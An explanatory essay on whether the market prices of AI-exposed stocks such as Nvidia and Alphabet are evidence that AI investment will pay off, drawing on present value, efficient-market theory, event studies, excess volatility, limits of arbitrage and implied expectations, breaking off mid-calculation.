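# Can the market prices of AI-exposed stocks be used as evidence of whether AI investment will pay off?

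## What it would mean for AI investment to pay off, and what a share price is

AI-exposed stocks are shares whose value depends noticeably on revenue from artificial intelligence or on its costs. They include chip makers such as Nvidia, companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft, developers of AI models such as Anthropic, and software firms whose products AI may displace. Some of these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. People who expect them to earn this money back often cite high share prices as the forecast of investors with their own money at stake, and people who doubt it often cite sharp falls in the same way. After one such fall, on 4 December 2026, the Associated Press report *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the worry as whether AI can produce enough profit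 and productivity to justify the investment. But profit and productivity gains can go to different people, so this question has to be divided into separate ones before any share price can be used as evidence.

### Shares, cash and present value

A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and it entitles its holder to part of whatever cash the company pays its owners, either as dividends or by buying back its own shares. The price of one share times the number of shares is the company's market capitalisation. This figure is based on the latest trades, which involve only a small fraction of the shares. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day in late October, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) put the loss of market value at $500 billion, which implies a capitalisation of nearly $4 trillion the day before. Alphabet had as much money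 in the bank as before, because the loss came from investors trading its shares with one another at a lower price.

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the largest cloud companies' spending, quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its life, so a $60 server that lasts six years takes $10 off each year's profit, although the company pays the full $60 at the start.

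Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, leaves out that smoothing. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in that quarter, made worse by a European Commission fine and a large inventory bill. Amazon's went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, as Chittum reported. So a company can show a healthy profit while more cash goes out than comes in. Negative free cash flow is weak evidence by itself, since any company that builds first and sells later has it for a while, but it does mean that the case for the shares depends on cash the company has yet to receive.

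To compare later cash with cash today, investors use present value: what a future payment is worth now, after discounting for time and risk. The discount rate is the yearly return they require. It consists of a safe interest rate, for which the yield on US government bonds is the usual stand-in, plus a premium for risk. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 10% it is worth about $39. Add up every future payment and you get the textbook price of a share:

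price = sum, over every future year t, of (expected cash flow in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, and the cash flow is the part that belongs to one share. "Expected" means the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probability, and this matters a good deal for AI. If a company has a one-in-five chance of paying its owners $500 next year and a four-in-five chance of paying nothing, its expected cash flow is $100, and a price a little under $100 could be sensible even though the company will probably fail.

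In practice, nobody forecasts every year separately. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the version that analysts use, which forecasts free cash flow up to some year T and then adds a "terminal value" for everything after it. For example, a share might pay nothing for five years and then $10 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments will be worth $100 at the end of year five, or about $62 today. A five-year forecast for this share consists of zeros, so the whole price is terminal value. If the discount rate falls to 9%, the price rises to about $72, a gain of 16%, even though expected payments haven't changed. Raising the expected payment to about $11.60 at the original discount rate would have the same effect, and an outsider who sees only the price can't tell which of the two happened.

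The forecasts are no easier to make. Wang and Chen point out that the same revenue growth can justify very different values once an analyst accounts for power, cooling and equipment replacement at a data centre company, or for competition and the cost of running the models at a model developer.

### The AI companies, and who pays whom

Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers and argue that one layer can be overpriced while another has solid support. Their layers include semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, data centres, power, foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run), applications, agents and startups. A coarser division is enough to trace how money moves through the industry.

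| Layer | Examples | Who pays them | Whom they pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Cloud companies and other owners of data centres | Chip factories and equipment suppliers |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, CoreWeave | Model developers and businesses that rent computing power | Chip makers, data centre builders, power companies |
| Data centre builders | Developers that put up a site and lease it out | Cloud companies and other tenants | Construction firms, equipment suppliers, lenders |
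| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Businesses and individuals who use the models | Cloud companies, staff |
| Software firms at risk | Sellers of programs whose work AI might do more cheaply | Their existing customers | Staff, cloud companies |

CoreWeave, the simplest case, buys AI chips and rents out access to them. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, do the same on a much bigger scale alongside other businesses, and several also develop models. Some arrangements separate ownership from use. According to Fitzgerald, Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

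The most important point in the table is that one company's revenue is often another's capital expenditure. When a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips, the chip maker books the sale immediately, while the cloud company has about six years to earn the money back from customers. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a recent quarter, as Croucher (2026) notes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many other buyers use Nvidia's chips, and some, including Google and Meta, use computing power in their own products. But they show why large profits at a chip maker can't establish that end customers are paying enough to cover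 the cost of the chips.

Croucher reports that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data centre loans. Part of the demand for its chips therefore depends on its support. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

Software firms threatened by AI are hard to classify as AI stocks, because AI's success could push their shares down. Some companies could both gain and lose from that success. In the quarter that led to Alphabet's record fall, its cloud revenue more than doubled, but its search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% that analysts had expected, amid fears that AI was taking business from search. A drop in Alphabet's price could therefore mean that investors had become less hopeful about AI, or more impressed by it. The price also reflects everything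 else the company does, since no share pays out only the returns on Alphabet's data centres.

### Three meanings of "pay off"

When people say that AI investment will or won't pay off, they may mean any of these:

- The spender's return: the spending earns the company that does it more than its cost of capital, which is the yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require.
- The buyer's return: someone who buys the shares at today's price earns a fair return for the risk.
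- The wider gain: users and the economy as a whole gain more than the companies spent.

To pay off for the company that makes it, an investment has to earn at least the company's cost of capital, which is a harder test than getting the money back. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers that last six years, and its cost of capital is 10%. The servers have to bring in about $23 a year after electricity and other running costs. If they bring in $20 a year, the company collects $120 in total, but the investment fails because it returns less than 10% a year.

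The buyer's return depends on the share's price as well as on how the business performs. If a share's future payouts have a present value of $80, someone who buys it for $120 has overpaid, however well the company spends its money. The wider gain includes benefits that no company collects. When competition drives the price of an AI service down towards its cost, customers keep most of the value.

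An investment can prove useful even if many of the companies that made it do not survive, as happened with the telecommunications networks built in the late 1990s. Croucher recounts that capital spending on the networks soared and many bankruptcies followed, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used.

In a hypothetical example, a company raises $4 billion from shareholders and $6 billion from lenders to build a $10 billion network. Its rivals do the same, the price of capacity collapses, and all the cash the network will ever bring in, after running costs, has a present value of $3 billion. The company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose at least half. A new owner buys the network for $2.5 billion and makes a good profit. Over the years, users get service worth $15 billion more to them, in present value, than they pay for it. Adding the network's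 $3 billion in cash brings the total benefit to $18 billion, against a cost of $10 billion. The wider gain is therefore large even though the spender's return is very poor. The buyer's return depends entirely on who buys and when.

Conversely, a company may earn a good return on AI while the economy gains little, if it takes customers from a rival that would have served them nearly as well.

The pricing formula counts only cash that reaches shareholders, so it leaves out the users' $15 billion. A share price of zero would have been accurate for the network company but would not have shown what the network was worth. Share prices therefore bear most directly on the spender's return, and even then they reflect the rest of the company as well as its AI spending.

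### How much a price should change someone's mind

Evidence can support a true claim and still be weak. The likelihood ratio measures its strength by dividing the probability of the observation if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the observation supports the claim. If the ratio is below 1, the observation counts against the claim.

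Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI investment will pay off for the spender. Suppose also that share prices would be high in 80% of the worlds where it pays off and in 50% of the worlds where it doesn't. (These figures are made up to show the arithmetic.) High prices are then 80/50, or 1.6, times as likely if the investment pays off as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' theorem, seeing high prices multiplies the starting odds by this likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.6 to 1, a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

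The same calculation is easier to follow by counting. Imagine 200 worlds, in 100 of which the investment pays off. Prices are high in 80 of the worlds where it pays off and in 50 of the worlds where it doesn't. The investment therefore pays off in 80 of the 130 worlds with high prices, which is again about 62%. Seeing high prices should raise a 50% estimate by only about 12 points.

On the same assumptions, prices that were not high would have been stronger evidence. They occur in 20% of the worlds where the investment pays off and 50% of those where it doesn't, a ratio of 0.4, which would lower the undecided person's estimate of the chance that it pays off to about 29%.

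Most of the disagreement about AI share prices is about the second assumed percentage, the chance of seeing high prices even though the investment is going to fail. If that chance is low, say 10%, the ratio is 8 and the probability that the investment will pay off rises to 89%. If it is high, say 75%, because investors get carried away by new technologies or because discount rates happen to be low, the probability barely rises, to 52%. The fact that prices are high doesn't show which of these percentages is closer to the truth.

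The ratio also depends on what "pay off" means. If it means a good return for someone who buys the shares, the ratio could easily fall below 1, because paying more for the same stream of cash lowers the return. A high price can therefore be evidence that the companies' spending will pay off and that buying their shares will not.

### The market in early December 2026

On Friday 4 December 2026, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, and the Nasdaq Composite, which leans more heavily towards technology, fell 2.37% to 24,186.78. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02%, according to Xinhua. Chip stocks had fallen much further. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX Semiconductor Index closed that day at 9,362.48, about 36% below its record close of 22 June. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*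 (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index lost a quarter of its value over October and November but was still 33% higher at the end of November than at the start of the year. Spending had not fallen with share prices. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and at the end of October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 as a whole.

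## Why share prices might forecast profits, and what can stop them

Anyone who reads the recent fall in chip stocks as a warning about AI profits, or who read the earlier rise as a promise of them, relies on an argument like this:

1. People with money at stake gather information about companies' future profits.
2. Their trades push a share's price to an estimate that pools what they know.
3. The price of an AI-exposed share depends mainly on profits from AI.
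4. So a high price shows that investors expect high AI profits.
5. Expectations pooled in this way are reliable.

If all five premises hold, high prices are good evidence that AI spending will earn the companies more than their cost of capital, and low prices are evidence that it won't. The first two premises concern share prices in general, and economists debated them long before AI stocks existed. The evidence for them is mixed, since traders have sometimes uncovered a hidden fact within an hour but have also left obvious errors uncorrected for months.

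### How trading can pool knowledge

The idea behind the first two premises owes a lot to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that running an economy would be simple for anyone who had all the relevant information, but nobody does, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices help people respond to events they don't know about. In Hayek's example, retold in Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society*, something disrupts the supply of tin. People who use tin don't need to know what happened. They see a higher price and use less tin or look for a substitute.

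Share prices could similarly combine what different investors know. One investor counts server deliveries, another knows how many chips sit idle, and a third talks to the businesses that are supposed to buy AI services. Each buys if the share looks cheap and sells if it looks expensive. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that if traders have evidence of high future value that the price doesn't yet reflect, they compete to buy, which raises the price until it does. They don't have to meet, agree or explain their reasons.

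If the price of tin is too low, users run short within weeks, and the shortage corrects the price. No such shortage corrects a share price that is too high because investors expect too much profit in 2035, so the price may stay too high until actual profits are known.

The usual name for a market in which the pooling works is an efficient market. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defined it as one where prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted the evidence by which information he meant:

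- In the weak form, prices reflect everything that past prices could reveal, so nobody can profit from studying charts.
- In the semi-strong form, they also reflect public information, such as earnings announcements.
- In the strong form, they reflect private information too, including what only company insiders know.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms, and limited evidence against the strong form. He also wrote that a market would certainly be efficient if trading cost nothing, information were free to all, and everyone agreed on what it implied. Real markets meet none of these conditions, but he pointed out that a market might still be efficient, for example if enough investors have ready access to the information.

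An efficient price can still be wrong, because even under the strong form it reflects only what somebody already knows. If nobody knows how much businesses will pay for AI in 2035, an efficient price will be a good average over the possibilities, but it may still turn out far too high or far too low.

### The Challenger disaster

A striking case for the first two premises is the stock market's reaction to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger shortly after launch, at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four listed companies had major roles in the shuttle programme, and the public did not know which of them, if any, was to blame. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) carried out an event study of that day, comparing the shares' movements around the news with their normal movements over the previous three months.

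| Company | Its part in the shuttle | Return on the day | Size relative to a normal day's variation | Share of sales from NASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | Solid-fuel booster rockets | −11.86% | 6.5 standard deviations | 18.2% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.25% | 1.9 | 11.0% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.48% | 1.4 | 11.9% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.14% | 1.6 | 8.5% |

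The news reached the trading floor at 11:47. Five minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sell orders so outweighed buy orders. Shares in the other three companies dropped by between 5% and 8.5% at their lowest, then recovered much of the loss. Morton Thiokol reopened 6% down and kept falling. In June, after more than four months of work, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed because they lost their resilience in the cold.

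Maloney and Mulherin argue that Morton Thiokol's shares fell further than its dependence on the shuttle can explain. It depended on the shuttle more than the other companies did, so its shares might have fallen furthest whoever was at fault. But going by the last column of the table, NASA's share of Morton Thiokol's sales was somewhat less than twice its share of the others' sales. That would justify a fall of about 4.5%, and the shares fell nearly 12%. The journalist James Surowiecki, who retold the case in a book, granted in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that dependence on the shuttle may explain part of the gap, but added that the company also made car airbags, salt and chemicals.

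The size of the fall also looks about right in hindsight. The company lost about $200 million in market value, and Maloney and Mulherin put the disaster's later cost to it at $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, about $40 million of profit forgone on repair work, and about $150 million of profit lost when it dropped out of bidding for the next generation of boosters. The match is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of the total is a rough, undiscounted guess about that last contract.

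How the knowledge got into the price is unknown. The price moved as if informed traders had pushed it, but Maloney and Mulherin could not find them. Morton Thiokol's engineers had the knowledge, and had recommended postponing the launch that morning because of the seals, but the company's insiders reported no sales that day (junior staff don't have to report theirs). Even if informed people made every sale between the explosion and the halt, they avoided losses of only $113,575 in total. Someone who bought shares in the other three companies as they fell and sold at the close would have made 0.53%, less than the 1.13% that the Dow Jones index gained that day.

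With four candidates, traders selling at random would pick the right company about one time in four, so a correct pick is at most about four times as likely if traders had real information as if they didn't. The unusual size of the drop strengthens the evidence somewhat. But people retell the story because traders turned out to be right, and nobody has published a matching list of disasters after which traders sold the wrong company. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* also found that investors had picked out Morton Thiokol, though it found that they took days to do so. Because it studies the same event, it is a check on the first analysis rather than a second case.

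The traders found the cause of an explosion that had already happened, and some people already knew that cause. A few questions about AI are similar, such as how many of a cloud company's chips are idle this month. But nobody can know yet whether data centres built in 2026 will have earned their cost of capital by 2032, because that depends on events that haven't happened.

### Why a price can't contain everything

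The first premise runs into a problem because research costs money. If prices already contained everything that research could uncover, nobody would earn anything by doing it, so nobody would do it, and prices would then contain none of what research could uncover. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Traders can pay a fee to learn one part of the risky asset's payoff in advance, but nobody can learn the other part. Those who pay the fee buy more when the news is good, which raises the price. The other traders try to infer the news from the price, but they can't do so perfectly because random changes in the asset's supply, called noise, also move the price.

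Without noise, the price would reveal the news to everyone for free, and no stable outcome exists. With noise, the market settles where paying and not paying leave traders equally well off. At that point the price is informative only up to a limit:

squared correlation between price and learnable news = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the fee, a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. A result of 1 would mean that the price reveals the news completely. (The formula applies when some traders pay the fee and others don't.)

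Suppose, for illustration, that half of the variation in the payoff is learnable, so n is 1. If research is cheap, with ac = 0.05, the result is 0.89, and the price reflects most of what researchers know. If research costs four times as much, the result falls to 0.51. If only a third of the variation is learnable and research stays at that higher cost, n is 0.5 and the result drops to 0.02, so the price reflects almost none of what they know.

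Research costs very little compared with the sums at stake in a company worth trillions of dollars, so the first premise looks fairly safe for the big AI stocks. The worry is n, because when most of the uncertainty is about things nobody can yet find out, research earns little, and even a price that reflected all of it would be a poor forecast. In the first example, where research is cheap, the price accounts for 89% of the variation in the learnable half of the payoff, and so for only about 45% of the variation in the whole payoff.

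In the model, the price ends up just as informative when there is more noise. Noise obscures what informed traders know, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects cancel exactly. This goes against the common complaint that ignorant enthusiasts have swamped the market for AI stocks and made prices less informative. However, Grossman and Stiglitz could prove the result only for a particular type of trader and a particular distribution of payoffs. It also depends on informed traders being free to bet as much as they like, which in real markets they often aren't.

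Their argument changed what economists mean by efficiency. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) conceded that the extreme version of market efficiency is surely false. He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information until acting on more of it would cost more than it earns.

### Do prices move too much?

If share prices are good forecasts of what companies will pay their owners, they shouldn't vary more than the payments do. Shiller tested this in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981). For each year since 1871, he calculated what American shares had been worth, measured as the present value of the dividends they went on to pay. He used a constant discount rate, removed inflation and long-run growth, and had to assume a value for dividends after 1979, when his data ended.

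Call this after-the-fact value p*, and the actual price p. If p is the best possible forecast of p*, then

p* = p + error

and the error must be uncorrelated with p. Otherwise investors could improve their forecast just by looking at it: if high prices tended to be too high, for instance, they would shade high prices down. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

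variance of p* = variance of p + variance of error

Since the error's variance can't be negative, the price should vary no more than the value it forecasts. Shiller found that it varied far more. For the Standard and Poor's index, the standard deviation was 50.1 for the price and 9.0 for the after-the-fact value. For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 on, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. He compared this to a weather forecaster whose predictions vary far more than the temperature. Even the Great Depression could not justify the crash that began in 1929, because dividends were well below their long-run path in only four years of the 1930s.

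*From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance* (Shiller, 2003) reviews several replies from defenders of efficient markets. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton objected that managers deliberately smooth dividends, which can make prices look too volatile over any limited period. Kenneth West then devised a test that allows for dividends without a fixed trend, and he still found that the variance of surprises in prices was four to twenty times its theoretical limit. Robert Barsky and Bradford De Long got results more favorable to market efficiency by assuming that the growth rate of dividends drifts without a fixed average. *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani, 2021) found that excess volatility was about a third smaller in data from 1963 to 2018, but still large.

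Another reply is that investors may have rationally feared, or hoped for, a huge event that never happened. Shiller doubted this because a century had passed without any such event, but he admitted that he couldn't rule it out. The possibility matters more for AI stocks than for the shares he studied, because many buyers of AI stocks are betting on the kind of change that his century of dividend data doesn't include.

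The most serious reply is that Shiller held the discount rate constant in his main test, so swings in the return that investors require could explain some of the movement in prices. He calculated that the required real return on the Standard and Poor's index would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5%, which he thought absurd. Others find large swings more plausible. John Campbell later found that most of the variability of the American market carried information about future returns, not future dividends. If so, a high price mostly means that buyers will earn less from then on. Campbell's finding doesn't settle whether they have knowingly accepted a lower return or made a mistake.

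### The joint-hypothesis problem

The dispute over discount rates is an example of the joint-hypothesis problem. To test whether a price is right, you need to know what the right price would be, which requires a theory of how much return investors require for bearing risk. Every test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of that theory, which is why Fama wrote in his 1991 review that efficiency by itself "is not testable". He gave this problem more weight than the cost of information.

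Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* uses the capital asset pricing model to illustrate the problem. In this standard theory, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Researchers have found that actual returns don't fit the model. Investors may misprice shares, or they may price them correctly but care about risks that the model leaves out, and the returns alone can't show which explanation is right. Wang and Chen make the same point about AI shares. A share that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have used a model that gets the risk wrong or leaves out the value of opportunities to grow.

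Event studies largely avoid the problem. A required return of 10% a year is only about 0.04% per trading day, so disagreement about the right discount rate could not explain Morton Thiokol's fall of nearly 12% in an afternoon. Fama therefore considers event studies the most direct evidence on efficiency, and he is encouraged that they mostly support it.

But they mostly test whether prices react sensibly to news, and a price can react sensibly even if it was wrong to begin with. Suppose a share trades at $150, the present value of its future payments is $100, and the gap closes by 2% a month. In the first month this lowers the price by only $1, which is hard to notice in a share that routinely moves by 10%. The gap takes almost three years to halve. Shiller and Lawrence Summers proposed models of this kind in the 1980s. In principle, tests on returns over several years should reveal such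 slow swings, but even six decades of data contain few separate periods of that length. Fama and Kenneth French found signs of the swings in American shares from 1926 to 1985, but these disappeared when they left out the years up to 1940.

Share prices seem better at forecasting differences in profits between companies than profits across the whole market. Paul Samuelson suggested that the stock market is "micro efficient but macro inefficient", meaning that differences between share prices are easier to justify than movements in the whole market. Shiller, the best-known critic of market efficiency, accepts this in his 2003 survey. He cites work by Randolph Cohen, Christopher Polk and Tuomo Vuolteenaho, who found that differences in later profits explained 75% to 80% of the differences between firms in the ratio of accounting value to market value. Prices do better here because companies'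 prospects differ greatly, and often predictably, so these differences outweigh the pricing errors.

If one AI chip maker trades at a much higher multiple of its profits than another, the gap probably reflects a real difference in their prospects. Prices are weaker evidence of whether AI stocks as a group are worth their price, because a mistake about AI that investors share would affect all of the companies together. In this respect the group is more like the whole stock market, where prices have been a poor guide to profits.

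### Why informed traders may not correct a wrong price

None of this would matter much if people who spot a wrong price could correct it by trading. In textbooks they do this through arbitrage, buying something in one place and simultaneously selling the same thing at a higher price elsewhere, with no risk and none of their own money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, use one of the simplest possible cases to show how far real trading is from this.

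Exchanges in London and Frankfurt both offer contracts to deliver the same German government bonds on the same future date. The London contract costs 240,000 Deutschmarks and the Frankfurt one 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is certain to be 5,000 marks ahead by the delivery date, but must deposit a total of 6,500 marks with the exchanges to open the trade. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader collects 2,500 marks from each exchange.

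Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000. The gap has doubled, so the opportunity is better, but the Frankfurt exchange now requires 5,000 marks immediately to cover the loss so far. A trader who has the cash can wait, but one who doesn't must close the position at a loss by buying in Frankfurt and selling in London, which pushes the two prices further apart.

Professional traders mostly manage other people's money, which makes it harder for them to correct wrong prices. Their clients can't follow the strategy in detail or tell whether a loss came from bad luck or incompetence, so some reasonably withdraw their money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund shrinks by its loss multiplied by a, which measures how strongly clients react to losses. Suppose a fund has $100 million, all in an underpriced asset, and the price falls another 20%. If clients withdraw nothing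 (a = 1), the fund has $80 million left. If a = 2, they withdraw $20 million, leaving $60 million, and the fund has to sell part of its holding when the asset is even more underpriced. Because managers know this could happen, they bet less in the first place.

Betting against an overpriced share is even harder, because shares have no equivalent of the delivery date on which the bond traders' two prices had to meet. The usual method is short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. Someone who shorts a share at $100 can gain at most $100, but loses $150 if the price rises to $250, and more if it keeps rising.

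Chip stocks in 2026 show how large a short seller's losses can get. By Ehsan's figures, the semiconductor index ended November up 33% on the year even after losing a quarter of its value in two months, so it must have been up about 77% at the end of September. A trader who shorted it in January because they thought AI chips were overpriced would have been down by roughly that much before the slide began, and by about a third after it. That trader may have been wrong about chips, but the losses would have been the same even if the trader had been right.

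### When pessimists can't vote

The second premise depends on the price combining everyone's estimates. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), the economist Edward Miller argued that it doesn't when short selling is difficult, because people who think a share is worth little can only avoid owning it.

Suppose 1,000 investors have estimates of a share's value spread evenly between $50 and $150, with an average of $100. The company has 100 shares, and each investor can hold one. The shares go to the most optimistic tenth, and the price settles at about $140. If the estimates were instead spread evenly from $0 to $200, the average would still be $100, but the greater disagreement would raise the price to about $180. In the original example, if every investor who thought the shares overpriced could borrow one and sell it, the price would be about $95.

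Sensible optimists ought to realise that the price doesn't reflect pessimists' views, and bid less. Traders can also usually borrow shares of the largest listed companies fairly easily, so Miller's effect should be small for Nvidia or Microsoft. It could be much larger for private companies, whose shares outsiders can hardly short. Wang and Chen count highly valued private model developers among the parts of the AI industry that look most like a bubble.

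The clearest demonstration comes from the technology boom of the late 1990s. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler studied 3Com, a profitable maker of networking equipment that owned Palm, which made pocket computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to hand the rest to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share was therefore worth at least 1.525 Palm shares, plus whatever the rest of 3Com was worth. At the end of the first day, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81:

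value of the Palm shares inside one 3Com share = 1.525 × $95.06 ≈ $145

implied value of the rest of 3Com = $81.81 − $145 ≈ −$63 per share

For the whole company, that comes to about minus $22 billion, even though the business made money and had cash in the bank. A share can't be worth less than zero, because its owner can always walk away. The joint-hypothesis problem can't explain the negative value either, because the same Palm shares appear on both sides of the calculation, so the same discount rate applies to both.

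The error was widely known. To profit from it, a trader had to buy 3Com and short Palm, but so few Palm shares were in circulation that they were hard to borrow, and those who managed it paid high fees. Buyers willing to pay $95 for Palm set its price, because most people who saw the error couldn't trade against it. The implied value stayed negative for about two months. The case shows that a price can be plainly wrong, even when the error is widely known, if betting against it is expensive enough. The conditions were extreme, so it doesn't show that errors of this size are common.

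Even traders who can bet against a high price may prefer not to. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel studied the same period using the quarterly reports in which large American investors list their shareholdings. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, are supposed to correct wrong prices. They held proportionally more technology stocks than the market as a whole, and tended to cut their holdings of particular stocks before those stocks fell. The reports don't show short positions, but the funds' overall returns rose and fell with technology stocks, so short positions can't have cancelled out the holdings.

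Brunnermeier and Nagel argue that the funds knew the prices were too high and bought anyway to profit from the rise. Alternatively, the managers may have thought the shares were worth the price and been good at spotting trouble early. Either way, their buying did nothing to hold prices down. Tiger Management, a famous fund that refused to join in the buying, lost clients and announced its closure in March 2000, the month technology stocks peaked.

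### How far to defer to the market

A wrong share price doesn't always offer an easy profit, as the cases above show. A careful investor who knew that a share was trading at double the present value of its future payments might still decline to bet against it. People who doubt AI share prices are often told to short the stocks if they're so sure, but they may have good reason not to, even if they're right. However, the obstacles that stop informed traders from correcting a price don't make a poorly informed doubter's estimate any more accurate.

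A reasonable approach is to treat the market price as one estimate and average it with others. If two estimates have independent errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of those errors. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an outsider estimates that it is worth $50. If the outsider's typical error is twice the market's, the market price gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is $90. If the typical errors are equal, the combined estimate is $75. In practice, the outsider has read much of the same news as the traders, so their errors are correlated and the outsider's estimate adds less than it would if the errors were independent.

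The size of the market's error depends on the question. The market probably makes a much smaller error than an outsider would in judging how a surprise announcement affects one company or how two similar companies rank, so it makes sense to defer to it almost completely on those questions. It has considerably less of an advantage in judging the level of all AI stocks together, because that level depends on profits many years away. Traders have no special information about what AI will earn in 2035, and those who think prices are too high have the most trouble acting on their view.

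Shorting a share that looks overpriced is harder than buying one that looks underpriced. A buyer needs only money, but a short seller must also find someone to lend the shares and be willing to risk unlimited losses. Other things being equal, prices that are too high should therefore last longer than prices that are too low, which makes high prices slightly weaker evidence about future profits. A sudden crash is an exception, because funds that have run out of cash, like the one in Shleifer and Vishny's model, may be selling shares they think are cheap.

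## What profits today's AI share prices require

To judge whether an AI-exposed share is too expensive, an analyst needs a rough idea of the profits that would justify its price. The analyst can estimate them by taking the current price, assuming a discount rate and a pattern of growth, and solving the present-value formula for the future cash flows. Analysts call the result implied expectations, whether or not any investor actually expects those profits.

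### Working back from a price

Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion, roughly Alphabet's value before its shares fell in October, and puts everything it earns into data centres for ten years. Shareholders get nothing until year 11, when they start receiving all its free cash flow, which then grows by 4% a year forever. Suppose also that investors require a return of 9% a year, and that the company has no debt and issues no new shares.

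Shareholders who wait ten years without a payment need the company's value to grow by 9% a year in the meantime:

value needed at the end of year 10 = $4 trillion × 1.09^10 ≈ $9.47 trillion

A stream of cash that starts at C next year and grows at a rate g forever is worth C / (r − g), where r is the discount rate. So the cash needed in year 11 is

C = $9.47 trillion × (0.09 − 0.04) ≈ $473 billion

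The $473 billion in cash that the company in the example would need, after all its costs, is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue, which is running at about $463 billion a year. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, that $473 billion will buy what about $360 billion buys today.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, some more than others:

| Assumptions | Free cash flow needed in year 11 |
| --- | --- |
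| As above | $473 billion |
| Investors require 8% instead of 9% | $345 billion |
| Growth after year 10 is 3% instead of 4% | $568 billion |
| The company pays out $50 billion a year during the first ten years | $435 billion |

Paying shareholders half a trillion dollars along the way lowers the profit target by only 8%, while cutting the discount rate by one percentage point lowers it by 27%. An investor who requires an 8% return and expects profits of $345 billion would pay $4 trillion, but one with the same forecast who requires 9% would pay only $2.9 trillion. The profits implied by a share price therefore depend on the discount rate assumed.

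A company can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually become larger than the economy. Large economies grow at close to 4% a year, including inflation, so assuming 6% growth forever can't justify a high share price.

### A price is an average and not a probability

It would be easy to conclude that buyers at $4 trillion think the company will probably make $473 billion in year 11. They may not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI succeeds so well that the company's future payouts have a present value of $30 trillion, and a 90% chance that they are worth $1 trillion. To investors who care only about the average, the company is worth

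0.10 × $30 trillion + 0.90 × $1 trillion = $3.9 trillion

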